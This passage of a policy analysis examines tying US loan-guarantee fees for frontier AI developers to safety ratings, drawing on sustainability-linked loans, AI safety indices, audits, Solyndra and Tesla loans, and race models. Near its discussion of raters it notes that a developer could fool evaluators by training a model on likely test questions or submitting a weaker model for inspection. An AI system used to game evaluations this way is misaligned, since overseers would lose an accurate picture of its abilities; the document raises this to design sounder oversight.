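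An imprecise rater also makes a stepped fee work more like a sliding scale. Suppose the rater's error is equally likely to be anywhere from five points too low to five too high. Each point of real improvement then raises the developer's chance of crossing an edge by 10 percentage points, which is worth $2 million on average. But the actual gains come in $20 million amounts and depend partly on chance, and a cautious finance director won't want to budget for them.

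A sliding scale with a few firm minimum standards seems the better design. It can cost the government up to $18 million a year more than a stepped scale, because it also rewards scores that fall between the steps' thresholds. The agency could limit that cost by starting the scale at a score most developers already reach, so it pays less for work they did before the programme existed.

### What banks' own schemes achieved

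Of the 131 agreements that Cuttino read, 78 already tied the loan's price to targets, and the other 53 let the parties add targets later. Meeting the targets cut the interest rate by only 1 to 5 basis points. Just over half of the loans offered the full 5, though nearly half of all the loans required the borrower to meet two or more targets to earn the maximum. About two-thirds also raised the rate by the same amount if the borrower missed its targets.

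In the same contracts, the interest rate depended far more on the borrower's financial strength. In nearly three-quarters of them, the rate could move by 60 to 100 basis points with the borrower's credit rating or debt level. Hewlett Packard's margin over the benchmark rate ranged from 100 basis points at the best credit rating to 162.5 at the worst. That 62.5-point range is more than six times the most its rate could rise or fall based on its target for the number of Black executives.

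JetBlue, one of the first American borrowers, had a $550 million loan tied to an outside agency's environmental and social score. Cuttino calculates that a cut of 5 basis points would save the airline at most $275,000 a year, while reducing an airline's emissions costs many millions. JetBlue would save that much only if it borrowed the full amount. Almost all of these loans work like a credit card, and companies leave much of the limit unused.

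The contracts also did little to make the targets demanding. The borrower usually negotiated them with a "sustainability agent". This was typically the bank that administered the loan, or one of its affiliates, and it had a business relationship with the borrower to protect. Many borrowers already had good environmental or social records when they signed. Ford's target for vehicle emissions covered its European cars but not its American ones.

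Checking was also inconsistent. An outside auditor had to certify the results in 52 percent of the loans, and about a fifth relied on scores or certificates from outside bodies. The rest used the borrower's own calculations. Missing a target, or failing to report on it, did not count as a default in any of the loans.

*Sustainability-linked Loans and Financial Benefits* (Luo, 2025) reports more positive results, at least for the borrowers' finances. In a sample of 5,965 loans made between 2016 and 2022, companies that took sustainability-linked loans were 5 percentage points more likely than other borrowers to have their credit rating upgraded within a year. Their shares returned 7.7 percentage points more over the same period.

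The loans may not have caused either result, because companies with good prospects may have been more likely to take them. Luo tested for this and found that these borrowers had not been getting more upgrades than others before the loan. The result also held when Luo used only the extra borrowing associated with new EU rules defining sustainable activities, which encouraged European companies to take such loans.

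The tests help, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In Luo's model, borrowers benefit only if the discount exceeds the cost of meeting the targets. A discount of 5 basis points on a $1 billion loan is $500,000 a year, which is too little to plausibly raise a large company's share price by several percent. Managers often know before rating agencies do that good years are coming, so checking for past upgrades doesn't rule out selection. The EU rules may also have affected European companies' credit ratings in ways unrelated to these loans.

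Luo measures credit ratings and share prices, which don't show whether borrowers behaved better. Luo summarises two earlier studies that did look at behaviour. Kim and co-authors found that borrowers with transparent loans kept up their environmental and social performance, while performance often declined among borrowers with opaque loans. Du, Harford and Shin found little evidence that the loans improved either performance or loan terms.

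That is a poor record, but it is weak evidence of what a larger discount would do. A fee cut of 5 basis points on the $8 billion guarantee would be worth $4 million a year, a twentieth of the $80 million offered in the example. Transparency still seems worth copying.

An AI programme could easily appear to improve safety only because safer developers are more likely to join. Suppose one developer scores 75 and another 45 before the programme starts, and only the first joins. A year later the agency could report that participants score 30 points higher than non-participants, even though neither developer had changed. To avoid this, the rater should score every frontier developer before the government announces the fees, and the agency should then report changes from those scores. The comparison would still be rough because there are so few developers.

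### Discounts that governments already give

The US flood-insurance programme has the most similar schedule. Under its Community Rating System, a town earns points for work such as mapping flood zones, keeping land free of buildings and warning residents. Every 500 points takes another 5 percent off residents' premiums, up to 45 percent. Some classes have prerequisites that a town must meet however many points it has, and only a handful of towns have reached the top class. The discount goes to residents, although the town does much of the work. An AI programme would have the same problem if a data-centre company borrowed the money and the developer did the safety work.

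Linking a fee to a safety rating gives firms little reason to become safer if the best rating is too easy to get, as happened with American deposit insurance. Since 1993, banks' premiums have depended on their capital and on examiners' confidential ratings. But for about a decade from 1996, more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing, because the insurance fund had reached its target and the law barred charges on well-capitalised, highly rated banks. Those banks could not lower their premiums any further by becoming safer.

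A discount can also disappear when the standard price falls. From 2016 the Federal Housing Administration charged 25 basis points a year to insure mortgages on apartment buildings that met a recognised green standard, compared with roughly 60 for most ordinary ones. In 2025 its parent department proposed charging 25 for all apartment buildings, which would eliminate the green discount.

KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, lends to people who build or renovate energy-efficient homes and cancels part of the debt once an energy expert confirms that the finished building meets the required efficiency standard. Borrowers who meet higher standards have generally had more of their debt cancelled.

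All these programmes grade things that are fairly easy to inspect. An expert can work out how much heat a house loses by inspecting its walls, windows and boiler, and the house will be much the same in five years. A bank examiner can demand a bank's accounts and draw on a long record of bank failures. AI raters have no such record, and the models they grade change every few months.

### How well AI raters agree

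The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers. Seven reviewers judged them in six categories, using public information and the companies' own answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their underlying scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. If a guarantee fee depended on the letter grade, OpenAI would get no discount for scoring 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind.

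The index is useful to the public but would be a poor basis for a fee, because a company that does good safety work without disclosing it can look much like one that does none. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered, five of the eight companies answered. Mistral, which came last, objects that the method doesn't suit developers that let users download and modify their models.

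The index also covers matters that a public lender may not want to reflect in its fee. The Institute lists the industry's turn to military work among current harms and, according to NDTV, criticised Anthropic's military engagements as "questionable". A US agency is unlikely to charge a developer more for selling to the US armed forces.

A company can also climb in a ranking while its standards fall. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the summer edition. Yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the same reviewers found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A fee should therefore depend on a fixed standard rather than on how a developer compares with its rivals.

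*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fixed standard. It scores twelve companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

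A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that higher scores are feasible now. It also suggests that a developer could easily lower its fee by copying competitors' provisions, even if it didn't act on them. If the fee fell evenly from 2 percent at a score of zero to 1 percent at a score of 54 percent, a developer at the median could save another $53 million a year this way.

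Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although the company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that is small next to a saving of $53 million a year, and what counts as a violation remains unclear.

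Raters agree fairly well on how the companies rank. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both the summer index and Stelling and colleagues' study. The two sources rank nine of the ten possible pairs of these companies the same way. They differ only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which Stelling and colleagues put one percentage point apart.

But agreement on order is not enough to set a fee. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5 percent. Under the 54-point schedule above, Meta would save about $31 million a year with the first rating and $7 million with the second. Stelling and colleagues say such gaps arise because they grade only the frameworks, while other raters also count things like published safety research. The public therefore has good reason to read several ratings, but the fee in a loan contract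 must be based on a single number.

The Stelling scorers also did not work fully independently. One researcher scored most of the criteria first, and colleagues then reviewed the results for consistency. A reviewer who has seen the first score may hesitate to disagree with it. For a loan, two raters should score each developer before either sees the other's work.

### What an audit would add

Better ratings require information that developers don't publish. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover a whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors could interview staff and examine training processes, records of computing power and the internal workings of models.

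The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, draws on more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

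A lending agency could let the maximum discount grow with the level of assurance. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Evidence behind the score | Largest fee cut | Most the developer can save a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | None | $0 |
| Level 1 audit | 0.25 percentage points | $20 million |
| Level 2 audit | 0.5 percentage points | $40 million |
| Level 3 or 4 audit | 1 percentage point | $80 million |

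Tying the size of the discount to the audit level would pay developers to give auditors more access. It would also keep the government from basing $80 million a year on a grade that a determined company could fake. But smaller discounts would give developers less reason to spend on safety. With a level 1 audit, each point on a sliding scale over the same 40 points would be worth only $500,000 a year.

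Current ratings cannot justify the full discount. The agency should begin with a trial year in which two auditors score every developer separately and no money depends on the result. If the two scores were usually within two or three points of each other, they could support a modest fee cut. If they were often fifteen points apart, the government would do better to pay for a few checkable practices, such as giving outside testers early access.

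### Keeping the rater honest

A rater that the developer hires and pays has a reason to grade generously, since a harsh grade may lose it the next contract. A developer with $80 million a year at stake could offer a lenient rater a great deal of business. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

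The best remedy is probably for developers to pay into a common fund that the lending agency uses to hire a rater for each of them. There is a precedent, since borrowers from the Energy Department's loan programme already pay fees meant to cover its administrative costs. A rater could serve a single three-year term at a fixed price, so that it could neither win a renewal by pleasing the developer nor lose the work by annoying it.

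Public money can also distort ratings. If a safety agency paid for the discounts out of its own budget, it would save money whenever it gave a low rating. The lending agency, by contrast, may hesitate to give a low rating to a company whose debts it has guaranteed. The rater should therefore be independent of both agencies, and money saved through low ratings should go back to the Treasury.

Raters can also become too close to the companies without any payment, because few people are qualified to do the work. Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, which had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its safety framework. G42 then came third of the twelve. The paper discloses this, and nothing in it suggests the score was unfair. But a lender should not let an organisation grade work it helped to write. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from organisations that test AI models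 and from a company that insures AI, which would stand to gain from a larger market for audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would help a loan programme most by repeating a random sample of audits and publishing where its findings differ from the auditors'. An auditor that was lenient with one developer to protect their relationship would then risk losing all of its business.

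A developer can fool even an honest rater by training its model on likely questions or offering a weaker model for inspection. Ford's target covered only Europe. To avoid a similar gap, the contract should cover every model above a stated level of capability, including unreleased ones. The agency can publish the categories and their weights so that a developer knows what it will be paid for, but the rater should choose the tests and keep them secret.

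Grades also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. After that, a fee based on their score might have rewarded promises the company was no longer making. Annual reviews are too slow when a developer can release several models in a year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid and expire when those conditions no longer hold. In the loan contract, a major new model, a weaker safety framework or a serious incident would each start a review of only the affected part of the score. Replacing a framework, for example, need not mean inspecting the data centre again. The new fee should apply from the date of the change rather than the date the rater finishes its review, to discourage developers from making changes just after an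 inspection.

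## Enforcing the conditions and keeping the incentive alive after repayment

A developer has little reason to fear a bad rating unless the government will act on it. The government's power to act is strongest before the developer receives any money, weakens as the money is paid out, and ends when the developer repays the loan, unless the contract extends it.

### Before signing and while paying out

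The agency can refuse to sign the loan until the developer has, for example, isolated its most capable models and let outside experts try to steal them. The developer should also declare in the contract that it has told the rater about every serious incident it knows of. If that declaration is false, the developer is in breach from the first day. The law firm's advice in National Law Review includes a similar declaration, that the borrower knows of no misuse of its models.

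Proving that a borrower's statements were false can take years. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) followed a four-year investigation into whether the solar manufacturer had misled the Energy Department when it applied for a $535 million guarantee. By then Solyndra had been bankrupt for nearly four years.

The agency can keep some of its early power by having the loan paid out in stages. Suppose the developer in the earlier example receives its $10 billion in five instalments of $2 billion, each after a safety check. If it fails the check before the second instalment, lenders have only $2 billion at risk. A default would then cost the government $960 million instead of $4.8 billion.

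Staged payments saved the Energy Department most of the money it had guaranteed for Abound Solar, which planned to make solar panels in Colorado and Indiana. In December 2010 the department guaranteed a loan of up to $400 million, but Abound had to pass technical and financial tests before it could draw the money. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Abound Solar Manufacturing, LLC* (2014), the department learned in January 2011 that the panels were underperforming by as much as 15 percent, and it suspended payments in February and March. It suspended them again when Abound missed its milestones that September. Abound had received about $70 million when it went bankrupt in July 2012.

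The department's monitoring was much worse than its contract. In early 2011 its independent engineer thought Abound's planned repairs would work, but its solar expert wanted to stop payments to the company because of the number and severity of the faults, which included panels that could catch fire. The department resumed payments in April without settling the disagreement or verifying the repairs. The employee who monitored the loan had never managed one before. The department denied that it had handled the loan badly, but the inspectors stood by their findings.

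An AI agency would face a similar problem if two experts disagreed over whether a developer had fixed a security flaw. The contract could require the agency to withhold the next instalment until a third expert decided.

### Why default is a weak threat

A threat to demand full repayment over a safety breach is hard to believe, because the developer knows how much carrying it out could cost the government. If the developer owes the whole $10 billion and can't repay at once, the government loses $4.8 billion to enforce a promise about testing.

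| Response to a breach | Effect on the developer | Effect on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the fee from 1% to 2% | Pays $80 million more a year | Gains $80 million a year |
| Withhold a $2 billion instalment | Has to find the money elsewhere or build less | Has up to $960 million less at risk |
| Demand full repayment | May go bankrupt | Loses $4.8 billion if the developer defaults |

Cancelling the guarantee would be no better, because it would punish the bank for the developer's breach. A bank that could lose its protection this way would charge for the risk from the start, so the guarantee would no longer make the loan much cheaper.

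The government can credibly threaten to raise the fee because it usually gains by doing so, except when the developer is almost out of cash. On the full loan, the extra $80 million a year isn't worth collecting if charging it raises the chance of default that year by more than about 1.7 percentage points ($80 million ÷ $4.8 billion). Withholding an instalment could also push a developer that short of cash into default, so the agency should schedule its most important safety checks early, when little of the loan is outstanding.

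The contract should set these penalties in advance, so that officials don't have to decide whether to impose them on a company they have been supporting. It should also allow time to fix a problem, which lawyers call a cure period. Thirty days might be enough for a missing report and ninety for a security flaw, but a developer that refuses to let inspectors in should get none. The government should still be able to demand full repayment in cases of fraud.

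### Solyndra's second chance

At Solyndra, the threat of default came from the borrower's side. The most detailed account is *The Solyndra Failure* (2012), by the Republican majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They were hostile to the Obama administration's handling of the loan programme, so the emails they quote are better evidence than their conclusions.

By the end of November 2010 Solyndra had drawn $440 million and was running out of cash. In December it was in breach of two covenants because it had not put $5 million into a required account and had not met the rules for reporting construction workers' pay. The department wrote that it was not waiving the breaches but would take no action if Solyndra corrected the pay reports by January 10. It then released December's $16 million loan payment, which the loan programme's chief lawyer later said it could not have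 done without sending the letter.

That month the department was also negotiating with Solyndra's main investors for new money. When it rejected their terms on December 7, they began to discuss bankruptcy. The department then proposed that if the investors put in $75 million and the company later closed, they would get that money back before the government got anything.

The law barred the department from letting other lenders be repaid first, but its lawyers argued that the ban applied only at the time of the guarantee. The department's outside law firm had taken the opposite view in a draft, though one of the firm's lawyers later called the department's interpretation reasonable. The new terms took effect in February 2011.

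IJGlobal's *Bankruptcies and investigations cloud DoE loan sunset* describes the Department of Energy's choice over Solyndra as unpalatable. The department could force a default, lend more itself or accept a lower place in the queue for repayment. The restructuring deal made sense on the department's own figures, since its financial adviser estimated that it would recover 23 to 42 percent of its money under the new terms, compared with 11 to 22 percent by closing Solyndra immediately.

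Staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, thought the department was underestimating what an immediate sale would bring. According to Physics Today's *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012), relaying a Washington Post story, OMB estimated the loss from closing Solyndra in January 2011 at $141 million. The adviser's figures implied a loss more than twice as large. Solyndra went bankrupt that September anyway, and by the following summer the government expected to recover $24 million of $527 million.

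Budget rules made it easier to be lenient. An agency has to budget for the cost of a modification, but a deal with a borrower close to default can count instead as a workout, which is meant to limit losses the government already faces. OMB staff initially concluded that Solyndra's deal was a modification, but OMB accepted it as a workout after the department objected.

An AI developer close to default could ask for relief from its safety conditions just when it is most tempted to cut its safety team. To guard against this, Congress could require the safety agency's consent before a loan workout changes any safety condition.

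### Tesla's early exit

The Energy Department agreed in January 2010 to lend Tesla $465 million to develop electric cars. Tesla repaid the balance on May 22, 2013. A few months earlier, the two sides had moved the final payment forward to December 2017, according to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2013). News reports called the repayment nine years early because they counted from the original due date in 2022, as in Engadget's *Tesla Motors repays Department of Energy loan nine years early* (2013). Tesla paid $451.8 million, including an early-repayment penalty of $10.8 million, or about 2.4 percent of what it owed.

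Tesla had also received some flexibility. Another filing by Tesla (2013) lists four amendments and two waivers of the loan agreement between June 2011 and March 2013. One change, in September 2012, revised the schedule for setting aside money for a payment due the following June. Eight months later Tesla sold new shares and $660 million of notes at 1.5 percent interest, and no longer needed the government's loan. Solyndra and Tesla therefore differed partly in timing, since Tesla also needed concessions before it was financially strong enough to do without the loan.

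Repayment also ended the government's longer-term stake in Tesla. The department had held a warrant, which gave it the right to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at $7.54 each, but the warrant expired when Tesla repaid. Tesla was selling new shares that May at about $92, so the warrant would have been worth roughly $260 million if the department could have used it then.

*In a Plus for Electrics, Tesla Repays a Big Federal Loan Early* (Eavis, 2013) described the repayment as a lift for an administration that had faced criticism over Solyndra. In a statement reprinted in ENEWSPF's *Tesla Repayment Shows the Strength of Energy Department's Overall Loan Portfolio* (2013), the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, presented it as proof that the loans were delivering results. Early repayment is good news for a lender, but a safety programme would have lost its influence over the borrower just as the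 borrower was becoming more powerful.

An early-repayment penalty would help only a little. At Tesla's rate of 2.4 percent, leaving the $10 billion loan would cost about $245 million. A developer would stay in the programme if its remaining conditions cost less than that, net of the discount it would lose by leaving. Developers with more expensive conditions would pay the penalty and leave, and their conditions may well be the ones that matter most.

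### Conditions that outlast the loan

A longer loan can extend the government's influence, but it also exposes the government to more defaults. At a yearly default risk of 3 percent, the chance of default rises from 19 percent over seven years to 31 percent over twelve. A successful developer can still repay a 12-year loan in year three.

A better approach is to separate the safety promises from the debt. The developer could sign an agreement that runs for 12 years from the date of the loan, even if it refinances or repays early. Chip companies accepted similar ten-year limits on expansion in China in return for CHIPS Act awards. After repayment, the government can no longer respond to a breach by raising the guarantee fee, so the agreement would need to state how much the developer owes for each kind of breach. It should also stop the developer from selling its most capable models to a company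 that hasn't signed the same promises. Otherwise the promises could end up binding only a company that no longer owns those models.

Refinancing gives the government a chance to check that such an agreement is still in force. Tesla needed the Energy Department's consent to issue the notes that helped pay for its early repayment. The department set that consent to expire on May 30, 2013, and made any failure to repay on the chosen date an immediate default. A lender to AI developers could likewise require a developer to reaffirm its safety promises before consenting to a refinancing. But a developer that raises cash by selling shares may not need the lender's consent, so the promises should continue automatically.

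The government could also make the discount repayable. A developer with an A grade for all seven years would save $560 million. If it dropped its safety work soon after repaying the loan, it would have to return that money, with the amount falling by a fifth each year over the following five years. This is more attractive to the developer than a late reward because it can use the money from the start. But a developer that has run into trouble may have already spent it, leaving the government with another debt to collect.

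### A refund in year 12

The government avoids that problem if it holds the money until after the loan ends. The developer pays the full 2 percent fee of $160 million a year, and the government sets aside the $80 million that an A grade would have saved. If the developer keeps up its safety work, it receives the accumulated $560 million, without interest, at the end of year 12, five years after the loan ends.

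For a developer that discounts future money at 12 percent a year, the refund is worth $560 million ÷ 1.12¹², or about $144 million on the day it signs. The same $80 million discount given at the start of each year would be worth about $409 million. The government's cost of the yearly discount is higher in the table than the $459 million calculated earlier because the table ignores default.

| | Yearly discount | Refund in year 12 |
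|---|---|---|
| Total amount | $560 million | $560 million |
| Value to the developer at 12% | $409 million | $144 million |
| Cost to the government at 4% | $499 million | $350 million |
| Still to be earned after the loan ends | Nothing | $560 million |

The developer gets 82 cents of value for each dollar the yearly discount costs the government, but only 41 cents for each dollar the refund costs. Paying interest on the refund at the government's own rate of 4 percent would raise its value to about $205 million and its cost to $499 million, so the developer would still get 41 cents per dollar. To match the yearly discount's $409 million value with a refund alone, the government would have to promise about $1.6 billion in year 12.

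The refund is therefore a poor way to attract developers. Spread over 12 years, it would cover a net safety cost of only about $21 million a year, so a developer considering safety work with a higher net cost wouldn't sign up.

The refund does much better at keeping developers in the programme. When the loan ends, the refund is only five years away and is worth about $318 million to the developer. That justifies continuing safety work with a net cost of up to $79 million a year. The yearly discount would have paid for almost exactly the same amount, but it would have stopped by the time the loan ended.

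It is probably best to give the developer part of the discount each year and hold back the rest until after repayment. If the government gave $60 million of each year's discount and held back $20 million, the package would be worth about $343 million to the developer at signing, and the developer would still have $140 million to lose after repayment. The balance should depend on when the danger is likely to be greatest. If models are most dangerous within the seven years of the loan, holding money back mainly weakens the incentive.

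### Mine bonds and reactor funds

Governments already make companies set money aside for duties that come due after profits stop. Under the US coal-mining law of 1977, a company must provide a bond before it starts digging. The regulator sets the bond at the cost of having someone else restore the land if the company doesn't. It releases the bond in stages, holding the last part for at least five years after replanting, or ten years in dry areas.

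The system's weak point was self-bonding, in which some states accepted a financially strong company's own promise instead of cash or an insurer's guarantee. Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Regulators later obtained firmer security for much of that amount, but had to negotiate for it with companies that were already bankrupt.

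Owners of US nuclear power plants build up funds to pay for dismantling their reactors, usually in trusts outside their control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the minimum for each fund with a formula based on the reactor's type and power and on the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. The formula leaves out some large costs, including storage of used fuel. The funds also invest in shares, and after the 2008 crash the funds for about a quarter of US reactors were below the minimum. Many of those reactors had decades left to run, which gave their funds time to recover.

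A safety refund should therefore be backed by cash or Treasury bonds. Relying on a developer's own promise to pay later would repeat the mistake of self-bonding, and a fund invested in technology shares would lose value just when AI companies were failing.

Setting the amount is harder than it is for a mine in one respect, because nobody can estimate the cost of an AI disaster the way an engineer can estimate the cost of restoring a mine. A large disaster would cost far more than $560 million. However, the refund only has to be worth more to the developer than the money the developer would save by abandoning the safety work, even if it wouldn't cover the harm.

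### Whether the government looks further ahead

The case for all these arrangements depends on the government caring more than a bank does about accidents in year 12. The government will probably still exist then, and the public would bear much of the harm from an accident. But most of the officials who sign the loan will have left. Twelve years include three presidential elections and six congressional ones, and Congress sets spending every year.

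The Solyndra emails suggest that officials sometimes plan only as far as the next election. In October 2010 the company planned to announce layoffs. According to an account of a conference call with its investors, the Department of Energy asked it to wait until after the midterm elections, though the department did not mention the elections. Solyndra announced the layoffs on November 3, the day after the vote. Steven Chu, then the energy secretary, testified that he had not known of the request and would not have approved it. The lead negotiator for Solyndra's investors, who had an interest in the outcome, complained that the department cared far more about appearances than economics, and the layoffs episode supports his view.

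A change of administration is a different risk. A signed loan seems to survive an election, though a new government may reopen its terms. In August 2025, the Department of Energy announced a fifth payment under a loan that the previous administration had signed to restart the Palisades nuclear plant. A month later, it announced that it had restructured another inherited loan, to the mining company Lithium Americas, and said the new terms better protected taxpayers.

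A contract gives the developer fairly good protection against that. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. The government also promised to start taking used fuel from nuclear power plants by 1998. It never did, and has since paid the plants' owners more than $10 billion in damages. In both cases the companies could sue for money, which is all a developer owed a refund would want.

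The public has no such protection if a future government wants to go easy on the developer. The two parties to the contract could agree to drop the conditions and release the refund, and nobody else would normally have the right to object. Congress could give someone that right by placing the $80 million a year in a trust run by an independent trustee, who would release it only if the rater certified the developer's work. If the developer failed, the money would go to a named recipient, such as a national laboratory that tests AI models. That recipient could sue if the trustee paid the developer without a certificate. A later Congress could still abolish the trust, but it would have to pass a law, and an agency could not waive the conditions in a private negotiation.

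## When cheaper borrowing raises the risk

A guarantee that rewards a developer for testing its models also helps it buy more chips. With more chips it can build stronger models, or build the same ones sooner, so the public could end up in more danger even if the developer meets every safety condition. This is the scale effect, and it is the most serious objection to rewarding safety with cheap credit. Other rewards can have the same effect, but developers borrow mainly to grow.

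OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described this mechanism in a 2025 interview and soon had to play down her remarks. According to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*, she said a federal guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount of debt the company could take on.

### A break-even test

Suppose the risk from a developer is proportional to the computing power it runs, and a loan programme increases that computing power by 10 percent. The total risk also rises by 10 percent unless the programme's safety conditions reduce the risk per unit of computing power. The programme makes the public safer only if those conditions bring the risk per unit below 1/1.10, or 90.9 percent, of its old level, which is a cut of more than 9.1 percent.

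More generally, if scale grows by a fraction g and danger rises with scale to the power k, the cut must exceed

1 − 1 / (1 + g)ᵏ

When k is 1, danger is proportional to scale. The value of k might be 2 or more if the worst abilities, such as designing weapons, appear only in the largest models. It could be below 1 if the developer uses the new chips to serve more customers with a model it already runs.

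The growth in scale depends on what the developer would have done without the programme. The table shows a $10 billion loan to a developer that would otherwise have built $50 billion of computing capacity.

| Share of the loan that pays for extra capacity | Growth in scale | Cut needed if k = 1 | Cut needed if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| Half | 10% | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| One-fifth | 4% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
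| None | 0% | Any cut | Any cut |

If the loan only replaces private borrowing, the scale effect nearly disappears, though the developer still saves some money. In the earlier example, the guarantee and the reduced fee left it $120 million a year better off before it paid for any safety work. That saving is about 0.24 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026.

A guarantee on new borrowing has a larger effect, because it makes each extra chip cheaper. If chips last five years and the developer borrows at 8 percent, $100 of chips costs roughly $28 a year, $20 in lost value and $8 in interest. The guarantee cuts the interest rate, net of the reduced fee, by 1.2 percentage points, so the chips cost about 4 percent less. A developer that buys 1 percent more chips for each 1 percent fall in cost would buy about 4 percent more. One that couldn't borrow at all without the guarantee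 could increase its purchases by much more.

Good safety work could pass this test easily. In the earlier ten-year example, it cut the yearly chance of a bankrupting accident by two-thirds, from 3 to 1 percent. Relabelled work would fail, because the developer would add chips without adding any safety. The agency can count chips much more accurately than it can estimate risk, so it should be suspicious of its risk estimate when the programme passes narrowly.

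### Cheaper computing power for everyone

The test treats the developer as if it had no rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race for a prize only one can win. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all:

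performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a stronger model is to make safe. A and B are constants.

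Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 (a 90 percent chance) to about 7.6 (88 percent). If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 (91 percent).

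Nobody seems to have measured θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, which would favour cheaper computing power. But training a chatbot to be harmless may be much easier than keeping control of a model that does research better than people.

Their equations also suggest a loan covenant that requires computing power for safety to grow faster than computing power for performance. When θ is 1.5, a developer that puts 10 percent more computing power into performance has to put about 15 percent more into safety to keep the risk the same. If the covenant only fixed safety's share of computing power, the risk would rise as total computing power grew.

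### Cheaper computing power for some

If the government subsidises one developer heavily enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and the developer can concentrate on safety. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100 percent. This result assumes that the developer wants stronger AI models only to beat its rivals, and such a subsidy would leave the country with a near-monopoly.

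Smaller subsidies to one developer can increase the danger. A guarantee that makes chips 4 percent cheaper would count as small, since even the paper's moderate subsidies halve the price. When safety and performance conflict fairly strongly, giving a moderate subsidy to the more productive developer is safer than giving it to the weaker rival or to both, because the leader feels less pressure to cut corners. When the conflict is very strong, the safest choice in the paper's example is to subsidise nobody.

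Giving the largest discounts to the most careful developers may also be less safe than favouring their rivals. Suppose two developers differ in how much they expect a disaster to harm them. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less worried developer was safer. Subsidising the more worried one leads its rival to cut more corners, whereas subsidising the rival leads the more worried one to cut fewer. If the developers instead differ in how hard they think safety is to achieve, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder is reliably safer only when they disagree greatly and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

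However, these subsidies come with no conditions. A fee linked to a safety rating would reward safety directly, and Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts to future research. Their results also come from solving the model numerically for many settings, mainly with two developers that can't leave the race. The results are a reason to check how rivals would respond to a discount, but they can't show that a conditional discount would fail.

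### A race for commercial leadership

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks why developers race at all, using the same scenario as his work on computing power. Three developers each choose how much computing power to devote to building stronger models. A developer that builds them earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys all three businesses.

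Each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. It will accept a month's delay only if this lowers the accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the developers would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance.

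Gan chose the strength of the competition to make developers race at this speed, so the model explains an assumed race rather than predicting one. The 75 percent is also an input, and if it is changed to 25 percent, the common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 percent.

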